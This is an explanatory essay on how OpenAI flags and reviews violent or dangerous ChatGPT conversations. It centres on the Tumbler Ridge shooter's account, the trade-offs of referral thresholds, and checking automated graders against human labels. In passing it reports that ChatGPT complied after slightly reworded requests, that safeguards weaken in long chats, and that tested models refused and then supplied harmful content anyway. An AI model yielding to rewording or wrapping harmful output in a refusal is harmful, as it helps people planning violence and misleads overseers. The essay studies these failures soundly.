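OpenAI describes its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software first scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, along with its surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says it does this because software can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

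The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account and tries to stop the user from opening another. Staff investigate a small number of cases in depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts about difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

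It is less clear whether a person sees every flagged case. In the April post, OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess flagged accounts. Six days later, in an update to *Transparency & content moderation*, it wrote only that its team "may review" flagged content. Users can appeal, but OpenAI doesn't specify in either document whether a person decides appeals.

OpenAI is also adding a step without a human reviewer. According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A wrongly ended chat does far less damage than a wrong police report, so it makes sense to automate ending chats first.

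The volume of cases also affects how much human attention each can get. OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It referred about 200 cases of possible violence to police in the third quarter, or about two a day, few enough that experts could spend hours on each. But OpenAI has not published how many cases its staff considered and decided not to refer, so it is unclear how many they had to review in total.

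### How private chats differ from posts

Usually only the user sees a chat, so nobody else can report it the way readers can report a public post. The company therefore depends heavily on software to find dangerous conversations, and may never learn of one the software missed unless a crime reveals it.

Intent may also emerge only gradually. A user might ask about a school's timetable one day and a past shooting the next, then write a week later that nobody will laugh at him again. Each message has an innocent explanation, and a reviewer who saw only one would probably dismiss it. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only across a long conversation or several conversations. According to Gizmodo, it has also acknowledged that its model's safeguards can weaken during long exchanges. The chatbot may therefore be least reliable in the conversations that contain the most evidence of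 intent.

Fiction and research make intent harder to judge, because a novelist and someone planning an attack can type the same request. Some rules avoid the problem by ignoring intent. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's new limits on detail about past mass attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking. Historians and journalists will lose some useful answers, but nobody has to decide whether they are telling the truth. A decision to refer a user to the police can't ignore intent, because it depends on whether the user intends harm.

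Questions about biology or computer security require specialist knowledge as well. A reviewer with no training in virology cannot tell whether an answer repeats a textbook or solves a problem that was blocking someone's work on a weapon. Agreement among several such reviewers would be weak evidence that they are right, because they may all lack the same knowledge. A specialist can judge how much an answer would help but may still not know who is asking, since a security engineer testing her employer's network may ask the same questions as a criminal. OpenAI's April post mentions mental health and behavioural experts but does not describe who reviews flagged questions in these technical fields.

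### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educator at the local secondary school and killed herself (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

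She had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and that people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke OpenAI's policy and whether to tell the police.

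About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some urged leaders to do so because they thought the messages pointed to real-world violence, The Standard reports. Leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. It has defended a narrow threshold by arguing that over-enforcement also does harm, for example when police turn up at a user's home, Seek Your Sounds reports.

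The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a potential risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the banned account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the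 town in April. OpenAI made 200 referrals in the third quarter but has given no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria changed its behaviour.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that company leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia.

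### Detection, judgment or the threshold?

Detection worked for the first account. Software picked it out from those of hundreds of millions of users, and people read it.

Whether human judgment failed depends partly on what the reviewers recommended, which is disputed. If the lawsuit is right, they made what now looks like the right recommendation, to call the police, and their leaders overruled them, so hiring better reviewers would not have helped. According to news reports, only some employees wanted to call the police. If so, the case was borderline in the strict sense, because informed people who knew the rule disagreed.

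The threshold most likely explains why OpenAI did not refer the first account to the police. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the staff may have been right that nothing in June 2025 pointed to imminent violence. They could have applied the rule correctly and still left the police unaware of a dangerous person. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account supports this explanation, though the company had an obvious reason to say so after the attack.

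O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests at least some of this work predated the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force, someone would still have had to go back and apply them to the banned account. Canada's AI minister later said that Altman had agreed to re-examine previously flagged cases. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

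OpenAI failed to detect that the second account belonged to a returning user, and it may also have missed what she wrote there. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed significant portions of the chats, found long fantasies about mass killings. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests but complied after she reworded them slightly. Human reviewers would have had no chance to judge the chats if OpenAI's systems never flagged the account. Follman asked the company whether they had, and it declined to answer, Vennavally-Rao reports.

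We can't conclude that employees who want to call the police are usually right unless we know how many other users worried the same employees and never hurt anyone. The invented figures below show why that number matters when real plans to hurt people are very rare.

| | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 |
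| Referred under a strict threshold | 45 | 100 |
| Referred under a looser threshold | 72 | 1,000 |

The software wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless users, yet 99.9% of the users it flags are harmless. Human reviewers using the strict threshold clear nearly all of these harmless users, but also dismiss half of the real cases the software found. Under the looser threshold, reviewers refer 27 more people who are planning violence and 900 more who are not, or about 33 harmless people for each additional real case.

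Better reviewers could improve both numbers, but somebody still has to decide how many needless police visits are acceptable. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report, according to Fortune (2026). The value of a referral also depends on what the police do with it. The province argues in its lawsuit that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but nobody knows how the police would have responded.

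### Human checks on automated graders

Safety tests can produce far more responses than people can read. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmful texts to translate, summarise or otherwise work on. They collected almost 110,000 responses and used OpenAI's moderation tool to label them harmful or harmless.

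To check the tool, two doctoral researchers in computer science independently labelled 600 randomly chosen responses, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was high (alpha = 0.89). The tool's consistency with the human labels was 0.81. Fewer than 1% of responses were ambiguous, in that even the annotators needed more context to decide.

The 0.81 appears to be a simple share of matching labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the alpha of 0.89. If between a quarter and a half of the responses were harmful, that alpha means the two people gave the same label about 95% of the time.

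If the "fewer than 1%" figure for ambiguous cases refers to these 600 responses, at most five were ambiguous, but the tool and the annotators disagreed on about 114. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore about responses the annotators thought they could judge, so human checks were useful here mainly for catching mistakes on cases that weren't borderline. The researchers found only limited signs that particular words misled the tool. For example, when a model explained that several slurs were derogatory and that people should avoid them, the tool and the annotators both labelled the response harmless.

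Two annotators with similar training are a weak standard, and one of them sometimes didn't recognise obscure harmful terms. The researchers also built their material from severe violations, so it contains few hard cases. Real chatbot conversations could easily have a much larger share of ambiguous cases.

An automated grader that does well enough on one test may fail on another. When Chu and colleagues varied the length of the harmful text and mixed it with harmless material, they found the automated tools too unreliable and had people label the responses instead. Annotation for the paper took more than 300 hours in total.

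Grading errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the grader reports:

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

If the next version halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.8%, and the company might conclude that its safety training hardly worked.

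People can correct this by checking a sample of the answers the first model flagged and a sample of those it didn't. They would find that only about a quarter of the flagged answers were harmful, along with about one in 230 of the unflagged ones. Combining the two results gives the true rate of 2%. The unflagged sample has to be large, because 500 of those answers would contain only about two harmful ones.

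### What models learn from labels of hard cases

When annotators give hard cases a default label for convenience, a model trained on those labels can learn the default as if it were correct. Chu's annotators labelled ambiguous responses harmless, including a remark telling someone to go back to a particular region, which may be harmless or abusive depending on the conversation. The researchers used these labels to check a grader, but a classifier trained on them could learn that the remark is harmless in every conversation.

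Chu and colleagues suspect that human preferences had a related effect on the chatbots they tested. Some responses began with a refusal and then supplied harmful content in another form, such as a "more polite" translation. In a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. If people ranked bare refusals below answers that offered an alternative, models may have learned to offer an alternative even when it was also harmful. The researchers did not retrain a model to test this.

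The HateXplain experiments described earlier offer somewhat better evidence, because classifiers trained on each rater's separate labels were less confident when they were wrong. An AI company that trained a classifier on its reviewers' separate labels might therefore make it better at identifying which conversations need human review, even if the classifier's own judgments were no more accurate.

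### Privacy and fully automated review

People tell chatbots things they would never post publicly. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. If reviewers read every flagged chat in the example above, they would still read the conversations of 100,000 harmless users to find 90 people planning violence.

Fully automated review would be faster, and it would spare those users from having a stranger read their chats and reviewers from having to see the content. But the company would still be scanning everyone's chats, which worries Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that requiring chatbot companies to report users at a lower threshold would encourage corporate surveillance and expose more people to police investigations. The same requirement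 could presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

In a case that OpenAI has cited as a success, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see whether he or the chatbot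 had introduced an idea, or whether an alarming message was an answer to a question. Even a careful human review at OpenAI is of limited use to the police if they don't receive the whole conversation.

The main argument against automating referrals is the consequences for people like him. If software had referred everyone it flagged in the example without human review, police would have received 100,000 reports about harmless people. A stronger model could apply a stricter standard, but it might share the chatbot's weaknesses. A model that accepts a slightly reworded request as harmless could also clear the resulting conversation when reviewing it.

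A company could instead use a second model to reduce how many chats people read. If that model dismissed 95% of the harmless flags and kept 95% of the real ones, reviewers would read about 5,000 harmless users' conversations instead of 100,000. But they would never see the conversations of four or five of the 90 people planning violence. To find out what the model was missing, reviewers would have to read some of the dismissed chats, almost all of them harmless.
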